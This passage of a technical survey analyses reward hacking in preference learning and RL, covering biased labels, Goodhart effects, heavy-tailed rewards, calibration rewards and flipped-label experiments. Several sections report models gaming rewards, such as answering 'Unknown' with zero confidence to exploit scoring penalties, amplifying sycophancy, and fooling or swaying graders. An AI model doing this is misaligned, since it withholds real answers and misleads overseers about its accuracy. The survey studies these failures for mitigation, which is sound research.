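Ferrara and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with an assumption from outside the data. By default, the trained policy produces the attribute at the same rate as the reference policy, but a developer can instead set a target rate, such as one half. They describe this as a normative decision. The default is reasonable for a marker that should have no influence, such as a name that suggests the writer's ethnicity. It is more debatable for length, since some questions deserve longer answers.

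The ambiguity is even greater if annotators may also differ in how closely they read each pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of each choice as the true reward gap times an attention factor, plus a default lean towards one of the responses. With no restriction on the leans, any reward can explain any set of preference probabilities. If 74% of labels favour A, the log-odds are 1.05. This fits a reward gap of 1.05 with full attention and no lean, but it also fits a gap of −2, meaning that B is much better, with full attention and a lean of 3.05 towards A. According to the paper, neither a Bayesian prior nor a larger reward model removes this ambiguity by itself.

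If the leans are all zero and the attention factors are positive, the labels again identify the order of the responses, though not the sizes of the gaps. Identifying more requires information that ordinary labels don't contain. An experiment that shows annotators the same content at two lengths can measure how much length influences their choices, but it can't determine how much of that influence is an error. Position is easier because everyone agrees it has no value.

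### A padded answer under different losses

Suppose a concise response is worth 1 and a padded one is worth 0, but annotators add a length bonus of 2 to the padded one. They then prefer the padded response with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. The reference policy produces both equally often, and β = 0.5.

When the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, their odds under the optimal policy depend only on the learned reward gap and β, as *GARDO* (2025) points out for image-generating models. With the logistic loss, the learned gap is 1 in favour of padding, so the odds of the padded response are e^(1/0.5) ≈ 7.4. The policy gives the concise response 12% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.12. Training on unbiased labels would have raised it to 0.88.

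The true reward in this example equals the probability of the concise response. With unlimited data, other choices give the following results:

| Training signal | Learned gap in favour of padding | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 0.50 |
| Logistic loss | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Brier loss with logistic link | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Logistic loss with logit squeezing, k = 0.1, α = 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
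| Label smoothing at 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Forward correction for an assumed flip rate of 0.2 | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid loss | Grows without limit | Towards 0 |
| Logistic loss, then the reward passed through σ | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The Brier loss is bounded, but it is proper with the same link as the logistic loss, so minimising it gives the same reward gap. The sigmoid loss is also bounded and performs worst, because with a 73% majority its expected value keeps falling as the gap widens without limit. Forward correction does harm because it compensates for random flips that would have weakened the annotators' preference, and so strengthens a preference that was wrong to begin with.

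Squeezing, smoothing and limiting the range of the reward all help because they make the learned gap smaller, so the policy moves less. For these two responses, a bound weakens optimisation without changing its direction. All three methods would also reduce the gain if the labels were right. With unbiased labels, passing the reward through σ would give a true reward of 0.61 instead of 0.88.

The developer can cancel the weakening by lowering β. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on the reward passed through σ has an average true reward of 0.09, lower than that of the policy trained with the logistic loss at β = 0.5. More generally, a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds between any two responses by at most e^(1/β), which rises quickly as β falls.

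A correction that targets the attribute can do better. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making an unwanted behaviour more common than it was under the reference. They developed the formula for sycophancy, but it works for any behaviour that a developer can detect. For the padded response the penalty is 1, which returns the true reward to 0.50. Reaching 0.88 would require subtracting the whole bonus of 2, which can't be determined from the labels.

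### When the error outweighs the true reward

With many responses, training can lower the average true reward even if most pairs are in the right order. When β is large, so that the policy moves only a little, w is approximately a constant plus r/β. The covariance formula then gives

change in average true reward ≈ [Var(r_true) + Cov(r_true, error)] / β,

where the error is the learned reward minus the true one. An error unrelated to the true reward has zero covariance with it, so a small amount of training helps however large the error is. An error that favours worse responses has a negative covariance, and training does harm once this outweighs the variance of the true reward. In the padded example the variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.5.

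If the true reward and the error follow a joint normal distribution, the formula is exact at every β. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this case with a different model of optimisation, which keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the true reward has a larger variance than the error, the average true reward of the selected responses keeps rising with the threshold, even when the true reward and the error are correlated. They call this case benign, although the correlation between learned and true reward among the selected responses falls towards zero.

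For other distributions, strong optimisation can reverse the effect of weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, the average score of a group of responses matters less than its highest scores. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user's mistake and all score 1. The other half agree with the mistake, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 10, for an average of 0.1. Weak optimisation (β = 10) reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 48%, but strong optimisation (β = 1) raises it to 99%.

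A similar result has been proved for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. The change in any behaviour depends only on how the responses rank, so passing the reward through σ, which preserves the ranking, has no effect. In the padded example, for every loss in the table that was trained on labels, best-of-4 sampling returns the concise response only if all four draws are concise, which happens 6% of the time.

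Shapira and colleagues also prove that the size of the shift depends on the starting policy. If the starting policy almost never agrees with a mistake, there is little agreement for moderate training to amplify. When the starting policy gives the concise response 90% of the time, the logistic loss lowers the true reward from 0.90 to 0.55 instead of from 0.50 to 0.12.

### Rare but enormous reward errors

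A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy achieves that reward without exceeding the limit.

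Such a policy behaves like the reference most of the time and occasionally gives a response with an extremely high score. Suppose the reference produces a score above t with probability 1/t³. Responses that score above 1,000 then have an average score of 1,500, so a policy that gives them with probability 0.01 gains about 15 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead gives responses scoring above a million with probability 0.00001, the gain is the same but the divergence is 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability falls as e^(−t), the first policy would have a divergence of 9.9.

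If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy so close to the reference can hardly have a much higher true reward than the reference does. Its huge learned reward is therefore almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They note that their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might find others. The formula for the optimal policy does not apply when r is heavy-tailed, because the average of e^(r/β) is then infinite.

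The result is the opposite when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimised policy's expected true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. Independence is essential. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is large only for mediocre responses, so almost all responses with extreme learned rewards are mediocre.

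Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make heavy-tailed errors more harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the general pattern: optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the true reward's. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the largest errors occur on the worst responses, and strong selection drives the true reward to its minimum. In their example, a lighter error tail makes the decline faster, so tail weight alone does not determine how much harm optimisation does.

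Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of possible texts, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

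Light tails were hard to reconcile with earlier experiments in which optimising a policy strongly against a small reward model eventually reduced the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors depend on quality. If so, systematic errors would be a concern even where extreme ones are absent.

### What limiting the reward can and cannot do

Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case, because a policy then can't gain much reward while staying close to the reference. If every response's reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with KL divergence D from the reference can gain at most √(D/2) in average reward. For a divergence of 0.01, the gain is at most about 0.07.

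The limit on reward must apply to each response because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, rare enormous scores can still raise the policy's average reward even if that average is passed through σ. A bounded loss doesn't limit each response's reward either. Logit squeezing restricts the score gaps on the training pairs, but the reward model can still give extreme scores to unfamiliar texts.

Limiting the reward can reverse the direction of training when rare extreme scores cause the harm. In the example with agreeing and correcting answers, capping every score at 1 reduces the share of agreeing answers at β = 1 from 99% to 27%. The cap never puts a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one, but it stops a few responses from outweighing all the others. It does not correct the padded response, whose score is wrong by a moderate amount, as is typical of padded responses.

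Fu and colleagues give a different theoretical reason for bounding the reward. They prove that if the reward at every step stays between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Lower variance makes it easier to train the critic, a network that predicts future reward. The theorem concerns the stability of training and does not bound the loss of true reward. Passing the reward through σ does not by itself satisfy the theorem's condition, because the reward at each step also includes a KL term that σ does not bound.

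Capping the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed because a few very large gains and losses matter most. A cap would remove the agent's incentive to seek those gains and avoid those losses. Similarly, a chatbot's capped reward might no longer distinguish a good answer from an excellent one, or a poor answer from a dangerous one.

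## Proper scoring rules as rewards: proof and experiment

Bounding a proper loss provably removes one kind of reward hacking in a setting where the loss is part of the reward. A language model answers a question and states a confidence q between 0 and 1 that the answer is right. A grader, usually a program that compares the answer with a stored solution, then marks the answer correct or incorrect. The grader's verdict takes the place of the preference label from earlier sections, and there is no learned reward model.

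The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence q has no effect, so the model has no incentive to express doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the Brier loss of q from this reward. Its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for an incorrect one.

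### Being wrong on purpose

A proper loss is lowest when the forecaster is certain and right. A model that forecasts its own success can reach this minimum by answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. The grader marks the answer incorrect, as the model forecast, so the Brier penalty is zero.

Whether this pays depends on what an honest attempt would earn. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected reward is

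p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance of being right, and it is then p². Since p² increases with p, a likelier answer earns more when confidence is stated truthfully, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, the least possible. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence.

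The log penalty is also strictly proper, but it can make an honest attempt score worse than "Unknown". The reward is 1 + log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for an incorrect one. With honest confidence, q = p, the expected reward is p − H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the verdict. At p = 0.5 this is 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, while "Unknown" with confidence 0 still earns 0. The attempt has a lower expected reward than "Unknown" whenever p is below about 0.65.

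This problem arose in economics before it arose with language models. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) note that a prediction market on whether a company will release a product successfully may reward employees for sabotaging the product. They characterise the proper scores that do not reward such actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a related problem in which an expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the score should make the expert honest about both.

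### How large the penalty can be

A bounded loss can reward wrong answers if its weight is too large. With a weight λ on the Brier penalty, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has expected reward p − λp(1 − p), whose slope at p = 0 is 1 − λ. If λ is at most 1, the reward increases with p. If λ is larger, the reward falls below zero as p rises from 0 and returns to zero at p = 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt whenever the attempt's p is between 0 and one half.

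The same calculation works for any proper loss. In the Savage representation, the lowest expected loss at p has slope ℓ₊(p) − ℓ₋(p), where ℓ₊ is now the loss on a correct answer and ℓ₋ the loss on an incorrect one. The expected reward therefore has slope 1 − λ[ℓ₊(p) − ℓ₋(p)]. The lowest expected loss is concave in p, so it is steepest at p = 0, and the reward favours likelier answers everywhere exactly when

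λ[ℓ₊(0) − ℓ₋(0)] ≤ 1.

Under this condition, a correct answer with confidence 0 must earn at least as much as an incorrect one with confidence 0. The difference in brackets is 1 for the Brier loss and infinite for the log loss, so no positive weight on the log loss satisfies the condition. Damani and colleagues prove the result with the weight on correctness instead, so their weight is the reciprocal of λ. They conclude that for every bounded proper loss, some finite weight on correctness works.

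The proof doesn't need the reward to be bounded on both sides. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the rewards for correct and incorrect answers be any two smooth functions of confidence. They prove that a reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly or misstate confidence if and only if it is proper and meets the condition at confidence 0. For honesty to be the only best policy, the reward must also be strictly proper. One of their examples, the Brier-log hybrid, gives q for a correct answer and q + log(1 − q) for an incorrect one. Its penalty for a confident mistake is unbounded, but both rewards are 0 at q = 0, so it still gives no incentive to answer wrongly or misstate confidence.

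| Chance of being correct | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 2 | Log, λ = 1 | Brier-log hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward is a mixture of quizzes with different thresholds, plus constants for correct and incorrect answers, the first at least as large as the second. A quiz with threshold t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an incorrect answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The model answers in every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence and abstains in the rest. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is the hybrid reward. If threshold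 t has weight 2(1 − t), it is the Brier reward. The model never gains by being wrong, because a correct answer scores more than an incorrect one in every quiz it enters and abstaining always scores 0.

Restricting the confidence values can make the log penalty safe in practice. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest confidence a model could state was 1/202. With λ = 1/log 202, about 0.19, a correct answer at that confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0 and an incorrect one earns slightly less than 0, so the condition holds for every confidence the model can state.

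*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) guards against the same exploit with a cruder reward. The model states a confidence from 1 to 10, and anything above 5 counts as certain. It receives 1 for a correct answer. It also gains β when it is certain and correct or uncertain and incorrect, and loses β otherwise. These two parts alone meet the condition only if 1 − β ≥ β, so β can be at most one half. A third part of the reward is meant to keep the model correct on questions it originally answered correctly.

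The Brier reward works however close two answers are in quality, because the model forecasts the same event that earns the reward. Forecasts of other events are harder to reward safely. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers an expert who chooses an action and forecasts one of its outcomes. It proposes adding a proper score no larger than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. If the best two actions are worth 0.60 and 0.59, the score can be at most 0.01, which gives the expert little incentive to forecast accurately.

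### What the Brier reward did in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

The main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training for the "Brier only" rows started from the model already trained on correctness.

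| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
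| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier only, applied to the confidence text | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

The Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and removed most of the calibration error. The model trained with the penalty gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model trained on correctness only. This matters because a model could also get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy for every question.

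Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the prompt asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding that prompt to the model trained on correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The improvement was smaller in other tests. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched that error and was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. The error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21.

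With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward at honest confidence is −p(1 − p), which is as high for a certain failure as for a certain success. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its calibration was perfect. Applying the reward only to the part of the output that analyses and states the confidence prevented this without any condition on the loss, because training then left the answers alone. However, calibration was worse than with the combined reward.

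*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the method to sets of answers. The model gives K answers with a confidence for each, and its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss. Each answer's Brier loss therefore has a weight of only 1/K, well within the safe range. On medical cases with K = 3, the average number of correct diagnoses per set was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. But the first diagnosis in the set was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

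### When models took the exploit

The log penalty did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, although it rewards one according to the proof. Damani and colleagues got a collapse in an artificial task with many uncertain cases. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. The model was right 34.4% of the time with the Brier penalty, but with the log penalty it answered −1 with confidence 0 almost every time and was never right.

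Tan and colleagues found the exploit on ordinary datasets too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured accuracy by the number of relevant paragraphs they had removed:

| Reward | None removed | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, λ = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log, λ = 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
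| Log, λ = 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

Doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easiest questions and by more than half on the hardest, as one would expect if the model stops attempting questions it is unlikely to get right. The log penalty, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy further. Some of the final responses were "Unknown" with confidence 0. The Brier loss is bounded at both weights, so these results support the condition on λ, not just the need for a bound.

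The proof identifies the policy that earns the most reward, but training does not always find it. On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to almost zero, but Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy. On an easier mathematics set, the Brier penalty with λ = 2 did almost no harm. Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, lost accuracy on the modified HotpotQA with that penalty but not with the log penalty, the reverse of what the break-even points suggest. One likely reason for these differences is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already sometimes produces, so a model that hardly ever writes "Unknown" with confidence 0 has little chance of learning that this response would increase its reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stresses this limit for stated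 confidence.

Safe rewards can also give poor results. The hybrid lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for confident mistakes favour low-confidence responses early in training. Fewer of these are correct, so the model has fewer good answers to learn from. In some runs, including one with the safe Brier reward, average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The model probably used a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues repeated those runs and left the originals out of the main results.

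### A grader that makes random errors

The proofs take the grader's verdict as the truth. Suppose instead that the grader approves 10% of incorrect answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, whatever their content. An answer that is correct with probability p then wins approval with probability

s = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p.

The Brier penalty is proper for the verdict, so the best confidence is s, and the expected reward is s². An answer with a 90% chance of being correct gets a confidence of 0.73:

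| Chance of being correct | Best confidence | Expected reward | Reward with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 |

The likelier answer still gets a higher reward, as it does whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1. However, the label errors distort what the confidence means and shrink the differences that training learns from.

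Supervised training shows a similar shift. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that models trained on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 percentage points on average. With 10%, 20% and 40% of labels replaced at random, they were underconfident by 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points. Each noise level had one run. The corrupted data were also used to adjust the confidences after training, so the figures combine the effects of noise on training and on that adjustment.

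A developer who knows the error rates can undo the shift by converting each stated confidence s back to p, here with p = (s − 0.1)/0.7. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a similar correction for classifiers. It groups predictions by confidence, measures each group's accuracy on noisy labels, and uses the known error rate to estimate the true accuracy.

Backward correction can instead repair the reward during training. If R₊ and R₋ are the clean rewards for a correct and an incorrect answer, the corrected reward is (0.9R₊ − 0.2R₋)/0.7 when the grader approves and (0.8R₋ − 0.1R₊)/0.7 when it does not. The best confidence is then 0.9 again.

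Random grader errors make the log exploit more attractive if the grader never approves "Unknown". Answering "Unknown" still earns 0, while an honest attempt now needs an approval rate of 0.65 to break even, which at these error rates requires a 78% chance of being correct.

### A grader that approves wrong answers

Real graders often make systematic errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites earlier evidence of such errors, both accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, in programs that extract and compare a final answer and in small language models that judge it. Damani and colleagues found that grader errors on mathematics problems could make training unstable, and kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

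Suppose that some kind of incorrect answer always wins approval. The best confidence for it is 1, which earns the maximum reward of 1. With the random error rates above, an honest answer that is 90% likely to be correct earns only 0.53. The bound on the Brier loss does not prevent this, because the loss compares q with the verdict, and here both are 1. The Brier penalty even increases the incorrect answer's advantage, from 0.27 under the plain correctness reward (1 versus 0.73) to 0.47.

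A trick that fools the grader only 60% of the time would still earn more reward on average than an honest answer with less than a 71% chance of being correct. The model would state a confidence of 0.6 in answers that are always wrong. A calibration test that used the same grader would not detect this error, so the developer would need a more reliable check on at least some of the answers.

Stated confidence can also influence the verdict, for example if the grader is a language model that sees the number. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper scores then fail to deter a forecaster from manipulating the outcome. Suppose an answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and the grader approves it with probability 0.5 + 0.2q, where q is the stated confidence. The expected Brier reward is highest at q = 0.83, where the approval rate is 0.67, so the model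 overstates both its chance of approval and its chance of being right.

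## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

To test how well training with a loss works when some labels are wrong, researchers often reverse or replace some of the training labels by a known rule, then evaluate the model on labels they didn't change. They then know which labels they corrupted, whereas the errors in ordinary annotations are unknown. For preference data, the usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher.

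In these experiments, "clean" only means that the researchers did not alter a label. If the annotators favoured long answers, the test labels share this bias, and a model that copies it has higher measured accuracy. The test responses also come from the same sources as the training responses, so ranking accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model ranks the unusual responses involved in reward hacking.

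### Images with a wrong label on every example

One of the clearest tests of whether a loss needs a lower bound comes from image classification. Yoshida and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). They labelled every training image with a class chosen at random from the nine it did not belong to, so each label only ruled out one class.

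For this kind of noise, backward correction adds up the losses for the nine other classes and subtracts eight times the loss for the named class. With the log loss, a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a corrected loss of 2.3. If it gives the named class a probability of one in a million and divides the rest evenly, the corrected loss is about −91. Dividing the named class's probability by another million lowers the corrected loss by another 110, and this can continue without limit.

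The experiment compared this loss with two versions that have a floor. One is the older remedy that reverses the training update when an estimated clean loss turns negative. The other is logit squeezing, the penalty on large scores. Test accuracies, averaged over 16 runs, were:

| Loss | Floor | T-proper | MNIST, linear model | MNIST, one hidden layer | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet |
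|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | No | Yes | 81.5% | 83.1% | 28.9% | 29.6% |
| With reversed updates | Yes | No | 78.6% | 87.9% | 34.4% | 36.9% |
| With logit squeezing (α = 2) | Yes | Yes | 83.8% | 88.6% | 49.7% | 50.0% |

The floor mattered most for the two deep networks on CIFAR-10, which fits the explanation that flexible models overfit when the loss has no floor. Tuning the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised plain backward correction to 83.6% for the linear model, about level with squeezing, but barely helped the deep networks. A proper loss was not always better. On MNIST with one hidden layer, the improper method with tuned weight decay reached 89.2%, slightly above squeezing.

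Squeezing also discourages large scores, which could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the floor. To test the theory more directly, Yoshida and colleagues varied the exponent α in the penalty. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved as α decreased towards 1, then dropped abruptly to about the level of the other two methods when α went below 1, where the theory predicts that the floor disappears. Penalties with α just above and just below 1 are similar for moderate scores, so the sudden drop supports the floor as the explanation.

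The experiment did not include forward correction, whose loss is bounded below even without a penalty. It also measured only whether the right class had the highest score, which does not show how much squeezing distorts the gaps between scores.

### Comparing handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric losses on artificial preferences between MNIST images. Each image's true reward was its digit, and the Bradley–Terry model generated the labels, so a 2 beat a 1 with probability 0.73. They flipped a share of the labels at random and trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes through the data. The table gives the share of 1,000 test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

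| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Even without flipped labels, the sigmoid and ramp losses were slightly ahead. One possible reason is that the Bradley–Terry model itself sometimes produces labels that favor the smaller digit. This happens in about 9% of pairs if all digits are equally common.

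With unlimited data and a flexible model, training with the logistic loss would also identify the right winner of each pair, so the symmetric losses' advantage must come from limited data or imperfect training. Each pair had one label, and 100 passes over the data gave the network plenty of opportunity to memorise the flipped ones. When a label contradicts a confident prediction, the logistic loss has a gradient close to its maximum size, the sigmoid loss has a very small gradient, and the ramp loss has none.

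The unhinged loss is symmetric, but its gradient is the same size at every reward gap. Between no flips and 20% flips, its accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for the logistic loss. This smaller drop is consistent with the fact that flips don't change the unhinged loss's best solution. But without flips it was 12 points less accurate than the logistic loss, so the two were about level at 20% flips. Symmetry alone was therefore not enough for good accuracy, and small gradients on confident mistakes probably explain much of the success of the other two symmetric losses. The Brier loss with a logistic link also has small gradients on confident mistakes but isn't symmetric, so including it would have helped to separate the two explanations.

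### Random flips in language-model training

Nishimori and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B, a small open language model, on 20,000 pairs each from Anthropic's HH, which human annotators labelled, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. They compared variants of DPO. Here z is the scaled difference of log-ratios in favour of the labelled response. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses label smoothing, weighting the logistic loss by 1 − ε on the recorded label and by ε on the opposite label. ROPO adds a sigmoid loss to the logistic one. With the weights in this experiment, its loss is 0.25·log(1 + e^(−z)) + 3.48/(1 + e^z).

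The full ROPO method also filters out suspect labels and generates new responses, but this experiment used only its loss. Both cDPO and rDPO, the backward-corrected version of DPO, received the true flip rate.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each trained model's answer was more helpful than a reference answer, for 1,024 test prompts. The win rates, averaged over ten rounds of generating answers, were:

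| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
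| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did better than DPO in every column, but the flips explain only part of its lead. On UltraFeedback it was 3.0 points ahead without flips and 5.2 points ahead with 40% flips. The lead without flips may come from errors in the original labels, or the sigmoid loss may suit this training set-up better. The ten rounds varied only the generation of answers, so the averages do not show how much the results would change if training were repeated.

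Giving rDPO the flip rate brought no visible benefit. However, the paper's formula for rDPO has a plus sign where backward correction needs a minus, which turns it into label smoothing multiplied by a constant. If the code contains the same mistake, the rDPO row does not test backward correction. The paper's formula for cDPO also has its two weights swapped, but this is surely a misprint, because with ε = 0 that formula would train the model towards the rejected answers, and cDPO matched DPO when there were no flips.

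The win rates depend on the judge's biases as well as the quality of the answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that language models used as judges often favour wordy answers that are factually wrong. On UltraFeedback, the judge and the annotator are both GPT-4 models, so any bias they share would count as quality in both training and testing.

DPO's win rates fell by only about five points when 40% of the labels were flipped. The effects were much larger in other experiments. Xu and colleagues cite Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) as finding that raising the flip rate by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30%.

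Some of this variation comes from the data. Im and Li tested their theory about random flips by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, one about willingness to make acausal trades and one about a desire to remove safety precautions. The model had to learn which of two answers to prefer for each statement. In the first set, the average internal representations of statements with one preferred answer and statements with the other were 18.3 units apart. In the second set, they were 5.1 units apart. As the flip rate rose, accuracy on the second set soon began to fall roughly in a straight line towards one half, while accuracy on the first set stayed high up to a larger flip rate.

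The pattern was similar for the logistic, squared and hinge losses, but it varied by model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama separated the statements most widely and tolerated flips best, while a smaller 3B model did worst on both counts. A model's tolerance of random flips can therefore depend heavily on how well it already distinguishes the cases, whatever the loss.

### Flips that follow a rule

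Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on the content of each pair. They used a logistic formula to compute a flip probability from the features in their noise model (length, improbability of the text and reward margin). They flipped exactly the pairs whose computed probability was above 0.8, and adjusted the formula until the flipped share reached the level they wanted.

This procedure flips every label in one region of the feature space and leaves the rest unchanged, so the features determine which labels are flipped. For the affected pairs the flip rate is effectively 1, but the guarantees for symmetric losses and equal-rate corrections require a rate below one half.

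Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), is a forward correction in which a second logistic formula estimates each pair's flip rate εᵢ. Training alternates between this formula and the language model. The pull on a pair is the ordinary DPO weight, 1 − p, multiplied by

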